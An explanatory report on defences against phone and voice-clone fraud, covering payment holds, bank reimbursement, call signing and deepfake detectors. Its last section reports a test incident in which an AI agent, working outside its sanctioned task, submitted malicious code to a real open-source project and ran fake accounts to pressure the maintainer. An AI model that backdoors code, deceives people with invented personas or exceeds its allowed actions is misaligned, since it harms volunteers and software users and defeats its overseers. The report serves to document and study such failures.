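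No trial has tested the rule, so the case for it rests partly on its low cost. Suppose a callback takes $10 of staff time and stops half of the frauds it is used on, a deliberately low guess. At the FBI's average loss of $123,000, callbacks would pay for themselves if more than about 1 in 6,000 of the requests they covered were fake. Requests to change a supplier's bank details or to make a secret payment to a new account are probably fake more often than that. Routine invoices to known accounts may not be, and staff who have to phone about every one will soon start ticking the box without phoning, much as users approve familiar prompts from AI agents.

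A sensible callback rule covers new payees, changed details, unusually large sums and any request for secrecy, and it applies to each payment. The Arup employee made 15 transfers, averaging HK$13 million. A callback before the first would have saved all the money, and one before the fifth would still have saved nearly three-quarters of it if the transfers were of similar size.

Companies could measure how well this works by logging each payment that met the conditions, whether somebody made the call, how long it took and what the person called said. Many already keep such records. With the directors' agreement, an auditor could add a few fake requests to learn how many staff pay without phoning when the instruction seems to come from senior management.

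## Payment holds and forced pauses

A callback protects only people who decide to make it, but a payment hold also protects people who have no doubts, because it delays the money. Their fear or excitement may fade during the delay, and someone who is not on the phone to the criminal has time to look at the payment. Deborah Del Mastro learned the truth about five and a half hours after her phone rang. If the transfer companies had held each payment for six hours and let her cancel, she would have lost nothing, even though she never doubted the caller.

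### The British power to delay payments

Most bank transfers in Britain arrive within seconds. Regulations that took effect on 30 October 2024 let a bank delay a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the customer ordered it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, sets out the conditions in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

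- The customer authorised the payment, and it is in sterling and stays within the UK.
- The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer led to the payment.
- The bank establishes those grounds by the end of the next business day.
- The bank uses the time only to find out whether it should make the payment, by contacting the customer or others such as the police and the receiving bank.

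"Reasonable grounds" means more than speculation but less than knowledge. If a payment is unusual for the customer, the bank has reason to ask about it, but not necessarily to delay it. The FCA drafted a list of warning signs but dropped it after banks objected that fraud changes too quickly and that a list might push them to delay every payment that matched it.

The bank has to tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs from them by the end of the next business day. The notice should explain the risk well enough for the customer to understand it. Meanwhile the money stays in the customer's account and can earn interest, but the customer can't spend it. The bank must cover any interest or late-payment charges the delay causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. It also has to release the payment as soon as it is satisfied, so it can't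 make every customer wait four days.

The power does not reach a ransom that a parent in Britain wires to Mexico, since it covers only payments within the UK.

It is unclear how often banks use the power to delay payments. The FCA (2024) planned to judge its success by how many delayed payments turned out to be genuine or fraudulent and how long the delays lasted. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted. In the written answer *Payments*, Treasury minister Blake (2026) replied that the Treasury does not collect this data.

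### Making banks pay for the fraud

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives a customer into sending money. The duty covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who took too little care, for instance by ignoring a relevant warning. The duty excludes payments abroad and usually excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

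Banks have far more reason to hold suspicious payments when they must share the cost of refunds than when the customer bears the whole loss. A frightened parent may need to be almost certain that a call is fake before daring to check it, but a bank doesn't have that fear. Suppose that holding a genuine £2,000 payment costs the bank £20 in staff time and annoyance, while releasing a fraudulent one costs it £1,000, its half of the refund. Holding the payment is then worthwhile for the bank once the chance of fraud exceeds 20 / (20 + 1,000), or about 2%, although the law may require stronger suspicion than that.

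Victims have clearly recovered more money. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the duty, reports that banks returned £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses in eligible claims. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care. The 88% excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counted all such fraud losses on the main British payment system and found that the share reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Individual firms' rates ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms recorded claims differently.

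It is harder to tell whether the duty reduced fraud. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the year after the duty began than in 2023, or £73 million a year. However, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, losses rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025 (Seers, 2026).

The two figures measure different things. UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim paid, and included only the value of scams reported within six months. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so many claims closed in 2025 are for older payments, and many recent investment scams are missing from the evaluation. Victims of a distress call usually learn the truth within hours, so Frontier Economics' method suits that kind of fraud better.

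The rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics considers the duty a key cause of the fall in fraud, partly because fraud fell most at the firms that had the highest rates before. But firms with unusually high rates often improve anyway. The evaluation estimates that the policies cost banks £44 million to £56 million a year on top of the refunds. Assuming fraud would otherwise have stayed level, the policies must have caused at least 60% to 77% of the fall for their benefits to exceed those costs. Frontier Economics thinks fraud would have grown without them, which would strengthen the case for the policies.

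Some criminals probably moved to payments that the duty does not cover. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although they were already growing before the duty began.

Refunds could also make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator sees no sign of this, citing how few claims banks reject for lack of care. That is weak evidence, because the policy can only make people careless if they know about it, and just 24% of consumers in a survey cited by Frontier Economics did.

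### Singapore's restriction orders

Some victims keep paying after the bank and the police have told them that they are being scammed. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police restrict such a person's bank accounts. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains that an officer must reasonably believe that the person is about to send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money for one. The police can restrict the accounts only as a last resort, after other attempts to persuade the person have failed.

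A restriction order goes by default to the country's seven major retail banks. It blocks transfers, cash machine use and credit, and the person has to apply to the police for access to money for living expenses. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a total of about six months. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal and the Commissioner's decision is final.

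The police have rarely used the power. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 18 orders in the first year. In the first half of 2026, the police recorded 16,821 scam cases, and victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of them.

In *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, home affairs minister Shanmugam (2026) told parliament that nine of the first 12 orders were still in force in mid-February. The police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, and two had reached the six-month limit. The figures don't show whether the people under those two orders went back to paying.

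Singapore also has a milder hold that needs no police officer. Since October 2025, the major banks have stopped transfers when more than half the money in an account holding at least S$50,000 would leave within 24 hours. According to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, the bank either rejects the transfers or holds them for 24 hours so that the customer can cancel. A fixed threshold doesn't require anyone to notice that the customer is frightened, but a criminal who knows the threshold can stay under it by asking for 45% of the savings. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025) notes that banks may also stop payments for other reasons.

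### Holds and trusted contacts in the United States

American banks have less legal protection than investment firms when they delay a customer's payment. *Scammers Exposed* (Gunther, 2025), Senate testimony for AARP, an organisation for people aged 50 and over, describes "report and hold" laws that let firms delay a suspicious transaction while they investigate. Almost all states have such laws for investment firms, but only about half have extended them to banks and credit unions. In a bankers' association survey, nearly 90% of banks in states that had not extended the laws to them said the power to delay transactions would be helpful.

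Investment firms have the most developed rules. FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers, lets them hold a suspicious payment or trade by a customer aged 65 or over for 15 business days, and extend the hold to as many as 55. Brokers also have to ask customers for the name of a trusted contact, whom the firm may call if it suspects exploitation but who can't move money.

Benda (2026), testifying for the American Bankers Association at the same hearing as Del Mastro, asked Congress to protect firms from lawsuits when they delay suspicious funds in good faith. He advised customers to talk to a trusted person before making a large or unusual payment, but did not propose that banks collect trusted contacts. His advice depends on a frightened customer remembering it, whereas a bank with a contact on file can call that person itself.

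Who the customer names matters a great deal. Del Mastro might well have named her husband, who already believed the kidnapper. If she had named her daughter Sarah, one call from the bank would have ended the fraud. People who fear distress calls should therefore name the relatives a criminal is likely to impersonate, or someone outside the household who can reach them.

A trusted contact can also steal. Gunther cites US Treasury figures in which reported thefts from older people by someone they knew averaged nearly $99,000. Singapore's state pension fund limits this risk by copying up to two trusted contacts on notifications about important transactions, which lets them raise an alarm but gives them no control over the money.

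### How long a pause has to be

The shortest pause now in use lasts 30 seconds. In 2025 Google tested a warning on Android phones that appears when someone opens a participating banking or payment app while sharing their screen and on a call with a number not in their contacts. The warning has one button that ends the call and stops screen sharing, and the user has to wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google said the British pilot had helped thousands of people end calls, but it did not report how many would have hung up anyway.

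Thirty seconds is too short for the body to calm down. By Krugers and Joëls's timings, flexible thinking takes more than an hour to return. When the psychologists Sally Dickerson and Margaret Kemeny combined 208 laboratory studies in 2004, they found that cortisol peaked 21 to 40 minutes after a stressful task began and returned to normal 41 to 60 minutes after it ended. If the Android pause works, it probably does so by interrupting the caller's instructions and offering an easy way out.

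These recovery times suggest that a hold should last at least an hour or two. But they are measured from the end of the stress, and a caller who stays on the line can prolong it. Del Mastro heard the crying voice again after four hours. A hold therefore has to outlast the contact with the criminal, or somebody has to break that contact during the hold.

| Pause | Length | What it can outlast |
|---|---|---|
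| Android warning | 30 seconds | A few sentences from the caller |
| Singapore hold on large transfers | 24 hours | The stress response and a call like Del Mastro's |
| British payment delay | Up to the end of the fourth business day | Most frauds that depend on panic |
| US broker's hold | 15 business days, extendable to 55 | Some investment and romance frauds |
| Singapore restriction order | 30 days, extendable to about 180 | Many long frauds, but not all |

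The longest frauds don't depend on panic. Benda says criminals may spend weeks or months building trust before they ask for money, and that the victim's emotional attachment can make it very hard to intervene. The Arup employee was deceived for about a week. He faced no kidnapping threat, and time alone gave him no new reason to doubt. In such cases a hold is useful because it gives someone else time to bring evidence, such as a reverse search of a supposed lover's photograph or a call to the real chief financial officer.

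No published trial seems to have compared holds of different lengths. Banks could run one by randomly assigning suspicious payments to a two-hour or 24-hour hold and counting how many customers cancelled, how many frauds went through and how many genuine payments arrived late.

### Warnings and trained staff

The best-known study of bank staff is Virginia Tech's 2018 evaluation of AARP's BankSafe programme, which teaches employees to recognise signs of exploitation and step in. According to Gunther, who directs the programme, the study covered more than 2,000 front-line employees in 11 states and found that trained employees saved 16 times as much money as untrained ones. About half of the interventions by trained staff stopped the fraud before any money was lost. In one case, a newly trained teller delayed an older man's wire transfer, asked him questions and worked with the bank's fraud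 team to save nearly $30,000.

Gunther does not give the sums behind the ratio of 16. If the untrained employees saved very little, a few large withdrawals could account for most of the difference. Trained employees may also have recorded more of what they did, since one large institution reported suspicious cases twice as often after the training. AARP's estimate that BankSafe has saved more than $450 million rests on this study, so it has the same weakness. Even trained staff who had seen the danger failed about half the time.

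British banks have also set up specialist teams to talk to customers whose payments look risky. One firm told Frontier Economics that its fraud losses were about 50% below its forecast after it introduced payment holds, new detection software, clearer warnings and customer education. The firm made these changes together, so we don't know how much the holds contributed, and the only comparison is with its own forecast.

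Singapore's police and banks use data to find people who are being defrauded. In the first half of 2026 they sent more than 11,700 text messages to over 9,180 victims and estimated that this prevented losses of S$99.5 million, or nearly S$11,000 per person. The estimate depends on an assumption about how much more each victim would otherwise have paid. The messages reach people who do not yet suspect fraud, which advertising campaigns rarely do. They may work less well when a fake police officer has told the victim to trust no one else.

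Ordinary warnings on a payment screen are easier to ignore than a payment hold. FF News describes a survey in which 33% of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying, and 75% did not think that delaying payments for up to 72 hours was an effective way to prevent fraud. The 75% figure measures opinion, and a person who expects to spot every scam has little reason to see the point of a delay.

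### Coached customers, genuine emergencies and control over one's own money

Benda says that criminals coach some customers to lie about a payment's purpose or to distrust the bank employee trying to help them. This is the most serious weakness of the British power, because the bank has to release a payment once it has established that it should, and a customer who calmly explains that the money is for a new kitchen may convince the bank.

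Staff can reduce the problem by asking for details that a coached answer is unlikely to include, and by speaking to the customer with no phone in earshot. They can also seek evidence that does not come from the customer. An employee who suspects that a distress call prompted the payment could offer to ring the supposed victim from the bank's own phone, which the caller can't hear. Someone calm then makes the check, and it seems less dangerous to a parent whom the caller has forbidden to verify the story.

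Delays to genuine emergency payments are a harder problem, because fraud is rare among payments. Frontier Economics counted about 35,000 scam transactions a month on Britain's Faster Payments system, which carries roughly 5 billion payments a year, so about 1 payment in 12,000 is a scam. Suppose a hypothetical bank's software flags 80% of scams and 1 in 1,000 genuine payments. Among 12 million payments, it would flag 800 of the 1,000 scams and about 12,000 genuine payments, so the bank would delay 15 genuine payments for every scam it caught.

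Most of those customers would lose a little time, whereas a fraud victim often loses the money for good. Sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims, according to Frontier Economics, although reimbursement covers most of the rest. But a delay can seriously harm some customers, such as a traveller who must pay a hospital before it will treat her. Prompt release matters more here than compensation, and a bank can often check that the payment is genuine by phoning the hospital on its published number. If the bank can't make these checks at night or at weekends, a hold of several days puts genuine customers at a risk that a short one does not.

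The autonomy objection is strongest against Singapore's orders, which override an adult's considered decision about their own money. Al Jazeera's *As Scams Soar Singapore Decides To Protect Victims From Themselves* groups the Act with other recent laws that give the authorities broad discretion, and cites a critic who doubts that the right people will always be in charge. Appeals against an order go to the head of the police force that issued it. Ten of the first 12 people under an order had to ask the police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. Shanmugam said the government would not prioritise milder limits, such as a cap on each transaction, because banks would need to change their systems significantly.

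Singapore's government replies that the police use the orders only after persuasion has failed, and the total of 18 orders in a year supports that. The victim's decision is also based on a lie about who is receiving the money. That lie is a stronger justification for a pause to present the evidence than for six months of control, especially if the person has seen the evidence and still disagrees.

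People can avoid much of this conflict by choosing the restriction themselves while calm. About 589,000 customers in Singapore have locked nearly S$49 billion with Money Lock, which blocks online transfers of these savings until the owner unlocks them. Banks offer it mainly to protect against criminals who break into accounts, but it also slows down an owner whom a caller has frightened, without anyone else having to decide that the owner can't be trusted.

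## Phone systems that authenticate callers or detect fakes

A payment hold takes effect after a caller has persuaded someone to pay. Phone companies and phone makers can intervene earlier, while the phone is ringing or during the conversation. Some of their tools verify a phone number or device, and others estimate whether a conversation or voice is fake, but none can determine whether a relative is in danger.

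### Signing the caller's number

Criminals can spoof calls, making almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. US phone companies try to prevent this with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing calls. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates those companies, describes how signing works.

1. The company that puts the call onto the network decides how much it knows about the caller and the number.
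2. It writes a short record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade, signs the record with a secret key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
3. The company that delivers the call uses a matching public key to check the signature.
4. The delivering company can then use the result when it decides whether to label or block the call.

The grade, or attestation, has three levels. Level A means the signing company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but has not verified that right. Level C usually means it has no relationship with the caller, for example when it passes on a call from abroad.

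Even a correct A confirms only the number. Deborah Del Mastro's phone showed a number with no name, and a criminal who had signed up for that number could have received an A for the call. Signing helps more when a criminal spoofs the daughter's number, because no phone company could honestly give that call an A.

The system also has large gaps. It works only on networks that use internet technology, and many smaller companies still run older equipment. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the calls its customers received arrived signed, the highest share so far. According to TNS (2026), which supplies call data to phone companies, 85% of the traffic between the largest US companies was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller companies.

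Some phone companies also give good grades to callers they have not checked. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. The FCC also cites a bankers' association analysis of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of banks, shops and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B.

The grades still carry some information. TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-level calls. But a company that blocked every C-level call would block about 12 other calls for each robocall it blocked, including many from relatives travelling abroad. A kidnapping call from a live person would not count as a robocall.

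The FCC's proposal would tighten the rules for giving a call an A-level attestation and make phone companies vet the companies whose calls they carry. It would also require phone companies to block unsigned internet-based calls at every point on their route, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These changes would make spoofing harder, but they would not stop criminals from making signed calls from numbers they are entitled to use.

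### Comparing keys in a messaging app

Encrypted messaging apps such as Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage can tie a conversation to a particular device or account. In Signal, each phone creates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the app's server gives the public key to the owner's contacts. Someone who controlled the server could hand out a false public key and read or alter messages as they passed between the contacts.

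To rule this out, two people compare a code that the app calculates from both of their public keys. Signal shows it as 60 digits or as a QR code. If the codes on the two phones match, each phone has the right key for the other. The comparison is best done in person, because a cloned voice can also read out the digits.

Matching codes prove which device is sending the messages, but not who is holding it. A thief with an unlocked phone can write in a verified conversation without the other people in it seeing anything unusual. A replacement phone usually creates a new key, so Signal tells contacts that the code has changed. It asks anyone who had marked the old code as verified to approve the change before sending another message. Apple keeps the key that identifies an account in encrypted storage shared by the owner's devices, so the account can stay verified when the owner changes phones.

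A changed code is also weak evidence of fraud, since most people whose code changes have bought a new phone. The same notice appears when a criminal takes over an account with a stolen phone number, and contacts who have seen many harmless notices may ignore it.

During a distress call, a mother can silently check the caller's story by texting her daughter in a verified conversation, where a reply comes from the daughter's phone. If she fears that a kidnapper has the phone too, she can ask the family's agreed question. Key verification does little against a message from an unknown account. The fake Ferrari chief executive said he was using an unfamiliar number because the matter was confidential, and a company can defeat that excuse only by requiring payment instructions to arrive through a verified channel.

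### Software that listens for scam patterns

Other tools analyse what the caller says, not who the caller is. A perfect voice clone does not help a criminal get past them, because he still has to ask for money, secrecy and speed.

Google's *Use Scam Detection* describes software that analyses calls on Pixel phones without sending the audio to Google. When it detects a likely scam, the phone shows a notification, makes a sound and vibrates. The user can tap "End call" or "Not a scam". 9to5Google's *Scam Detection comes to Samsung's S26 Phone app* reports that the software does not run on calls from people in the user's contacts. This protects private conversations, but a criminal who spoofs a relative's number might avoid detection.

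Pixel owners have to turn the feature on in advance, which people who do not expect to be deceived are unlikely to do. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes so that both sides know the feature is running. A caller who hears the beep can order a frightened target to switch it off, which takes two taps. Star News Korea (2026) reports that Samsung turns its own version on by default in South Korea, with one alert for a suspected scam and a stronger one for a detected scam.

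The Korean phone company KT reported 90.3% accuracy for its scam-detection software on 1,528 flagged calls that it could verify, according to Commsrisk, a news site about telecoms fraud. This figure excludes scams the software missed and flagged calls that KT could not verify. The Asia Business Daily reports false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and debts.

KT also estimated that the service had prevented about 16 billion won in losses, based on an average loss of 41 million won (roughly $30,000) per case. That is about the average loss multiplied by 392, the number of flagged calls that KT linked to a police blacklist or to criminals posing as police or prosecutors. The estimate therefore seems to assume that all of those calls would have succeeded without the alert and that every alert worked.

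### Detecting synthetic speech

Deepfake detectors look for traces that a speech generator leaves in the sound. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. A rate of 50% is no better than chance.

| Evaluation | Equal error rate on easier audio | Equal error rate on harder audio | What made it harder |
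|---|---|---|---|
| *SENTRY* | 1.25% | 5.05% | A simulated landline, and a different dataset |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues | 9.5% | 23.5% | Compression unlike that in training |
| Li and colleagues, one leading detector | 0.15% | 49.4% | Social media clips in 14 languages |

*SENTRY* (2026) presents a detector that works during a call. The paper attributes much of the detector's drop in accuracy to the phone channel, which removes all sound above 4 kHz. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) found that a much simpler detector lost less accuracy under compression, but it was less accurate to begin with and ended up about as inaccurate as SENTRY's.

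The largest fall is in *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 detectors on clips of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms. All had error rates between 40% and 50%. The researchers attribute this to compression by the platforms and to speech generators that were missing from the training data. Training one detector on more varied fakes cut its error rate from 49% to 28%. The clips were not phone calls, and many of the detectors were trained on a 2019 collection, so current commercial products probably do better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper by a company that makes a detector, cites a test on fakes that circulated in 2024, in which the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time.

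Compression can also make real people seem fake. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) found that three detectors consistently gave high fake scores to genuine recordings after heavy compression, including a type used for mobile calls. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that error rates rose with heavier compression, and that with some methods the errors were mainly on real speech. A daughter calling on a bad line in a real emergency might therefore be flagged as fake.

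*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, comes closest to testing detectors on a fraudulent call. Its 80 volunteers acted out genuine and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre. They made the fake voices with tools they chose themselves, and either fed them straight into the phone or played them through a loudspeaker. Detectors trained only on standard research datasets did much worse on these calls than on laboratory audio. Training on fakes that the researchers had sent through real phone calls improved the results.

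When set to flag 1% of genuine voices, the researchers' preferred system caught 88% of the fakes fed into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.5 and 3.0, compared with about 0.6 for people judging commercial clones in the online listening game. The two tests used different material, but that can't explain all of such a large gap.

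The volunteers spoke as bank customers do, so the results may not apply to sobbing callers. The tools they used are at least a year old. A newer benchmark, run by the company Podonos, includes versions of its 4,524 clips that imitate landline and mobile calls. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), nobody has published results on those versions yet.

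### How many alarms would be false

If one call in 5,000 used a cloned voice, which is probably far more than the real share, a million calls would include 200 fakes. A detector that matched the Microsoft system's better result would catch about 176 of them. It would also flag 9,998 genuine calls, or 1% of them.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | 176 | 24 | 200 |
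| Genuine voice | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |

Only 1.7% of the alarms would be correct. Someone who received ten calls a day would get about 36 false alarms a year and, on average, less than one correct alarm. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 genuine call in 5,700.

More of the detector's alarms are correct if it runs only on suspicious calls. Suppose that pattern software first picks out calls from unknown numbers in which someone urgently asks for money, and that 1 in 20 of these calls uses a cloned voice. Among 10,000 such calls, the detector would catch 441 of the 500 fakes and wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 real voices, so about 82% of its alarms would be correct.

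Companies' own figures can hide this problem. GSMA's *device vishing and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study from the mobile industry's trade body, reports that the Korean company LG Uplus detected more than 5,500 manipulated voices in the first month of its cloned-voice alert and prevented an estimated 290 billion won in losses. That is about 53 million won per detection, as if none were false alarms. The estimated total is nearly three times the average monthly loss that police recorded for all phone scams in South Korea in the first half of 2025.

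### Marks on recordings and consent for cloning

Provenance marks instead label media when someone makes it. A signed record attached to a photograph can show which camera or program produced it, and some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to their output. Both work best on files that people can inspect later.

Provenance records and watermarks do little for a live call. A phone network carries only sound, so a record attached to an audio file never reaches the listener. The narrow frequency range and compression of a phone line may damage a watermark, and ordinary phones do not check for one. A missing watermark does not show whether a voice is real or fake, because a criminal can choose a generator that adds none and a real caller's voice has none either.

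Cloning companies could instead refuse to copy a voice without its owner's consent. The Consumer Reports test mentioned earlier, published in March 2025 as *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of the six companies lacked such basic safeguards. NBC Miami describes each company's check. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box saying they had permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without a clone from another company.

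How well Descript's check works therefore depends partly on how careful its competitors are. Criminals need only one permissive service, or free software they can run on their own computers. Consent checks probably deter the least determined criminals and can give police a trail to follow, but parents could rely on them only if adoption were nearly universal.

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation by Scammers* (2026) reports that she asked what they do to deter scammers. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, she also asked whether they verify consent, watermark their audio, scan for phrases common in scams, and stop banned users from returning under new accounts. The last two questions address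 misuse that a consent check misses, because a user who has cloned his own voice, or picked one from a company's library, can still make it say that he is a lawyer who needs bail money.

### Warnings and blocks

Most of these tools ultimately show a message on a screen, so their value depends on how often people act on it. The best data come from web browsers. In 2008, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong tested phishing warnings on 60 people. Among those whose warning interrupted them and made them choose what to do, 79% heeded it, but only one person heeded a warning that appeared beside the page.

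Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt later analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Even with no caller telling them to ignore the warnings, users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which were often false alarms.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, tested warnings during a simulated scam call. Ninety-eight people in South Korea listened to a man who claimed to be a prosecutor. They knew he might be a criminal. One group had no help, another received one warning when he asked for financial information, and throughout the call a third received an AI system's predictions of what he would say next.

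| Average suspicion when the caller… | No warning | One warning | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| asked for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| then announced a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The single warning and the continuous predictions both kept suspicion higher. The continuous predictions did little better, and with about 33 people in each group the difference could easily be chance. The researchers measured suspicion, not whether anyone would have hung up. They also point out that scammers can neutralise an alert, for instance by answering a "fake prosecutor" warning with forged court documents.

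A committee that reviewed the research for the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* concluded that even warnings given in the moment often fail. The earlier calculation about fear suggests one reason. A parent who believes that checking could get a child hurt might need to be 98% sure of fraud before checking. An alarm that is right 82% of the time doesn't make the parent sure enough, so ignoring it can seem safer.

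Some systems therefore send the result to someone else, or act on it directly.

| System | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Samsung alerts | The phone warns its user | The person on the call |
| SK Telecom's family alert | The company warns relatives about a suspicious call | A relative outside the call |
| KT's planned link with K-Bank | The bank can suspend withdrawals | The bank |
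| LG Uplus's server blocking | The network cuts off servers that control malicious apps | Nobody on the call |
| The FCC's proposal | Phone companies block unsigned internet-based calls | Nobody on the call |

Blocking spares the frightened person a decision, but it makes false alarms more harmful. If a phone company cut off every call that the detector in the example flagged, it would cut off 57 genuine calls for each fake. Blocking therefore suits signals that are rarely wrong, such as a connection to a server that criminals are known to control. Even then, existing FCC rules forbid a phone company to block a call to 911 unless it knows without doubt that the call is unlawful.

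Less certain signals are better sent to a calm person who can check them. OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026) describes a service that does this, launched in South Korea in April 2026. A false alarm only requires the relative to make a phone call, although some people will not want their family to know that a debt collector called. No available results show how many scams the service stops. But if Del Mastro's phone had alerted her daughter Sarah that morning, Sarah could have ended the deception by texting her father, who was at home and not yet on the line.

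## A software maintainer pressed by an AI agent

In the earlier fraud cases, AI was at most a tool used by a criminal. In July 2026, an AI agent pressed real people to accept malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was measuring the agent's hacking skills at the time.

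### The test and the fake engineer

AISI had set a puzzle in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran its puzzles 122 times with seven models. It left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

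In the worst run, the agent's permitted attempts failed and it turned to GitHub, a website where programmers share code and comment on each other's work. It chose a project unrelated to the test. A project's maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which proposed changes to accept. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the agent proposed a change containing malicious code and then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

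An outsider posted a warning that the change to myNetwork, a network scanner, hid malware. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with after more than 20 internship rejections.

The account that had proposed the change replied that the code was harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies, "I don't think your warning is fair." A second account, also controlled by the agent and in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, then agreed that the code was clean and urged the maintainer to accept it. *UK Cyber Test*, a summary of AISI's technical findings by the security company Socket, adds that the agent timed the comments to look unrelated. The agent also sent five file transfers under invented names,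 and AISI could not establish whether anybody opened them.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" himself. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The project's creator then rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI found no evidence that the agent's actions had caused real-world harm.

AISI's report says in one place that a maintainer caught the code, and in another credits a member of the public who opened it in an isolated environment. The Reuters account, which draws on archived messages and emails, suggests that Demir raised the doubt and the creator acted on it. Reuters could not reach the creator, so it isn't publicly known whether they already suspected the change or how much Lena Brandt's comments influenced them.

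### What false agreement does to someone who doubts

Demir wavered because he worried that he might have accused someone wrongly, and because two people who seemed to know the code disagreed with him, though nobody threatened him. He had already doubted the message and checked it, so the fake accounts were interfering with the fourth step, acting on the result.

As an invented example, suppose the maintainer was 90% sure that the code was malicious, and that an independent engineer would judge such code correctly four times in five. If one engineer calls it clean, his confidence should fall to 69%, and if three independent engineers do, it should fall to 12%. But an AI agent can invent three engineers as easily as one, and if the person who proposed the code also controls the engineers, their comments carry no information and he should stay at 90%.

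Strangers who agree with each other can sway people even when the right answer is visible. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often.

Demir's ally was a chatbot. The agent had no control over that conversation, so the chatbot's opinion was more independent than Lena Brandt's. But the chatbot came from the same company as the agent, and models with similar training may overlook the same flaws.

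Socket reports that running the code to test it briefly let the agent execute commands inside the isolated environment, although the agent did not get out or obtain any login details. On an ordinary laptop, the test could have caused the damage it was meant to prevent.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

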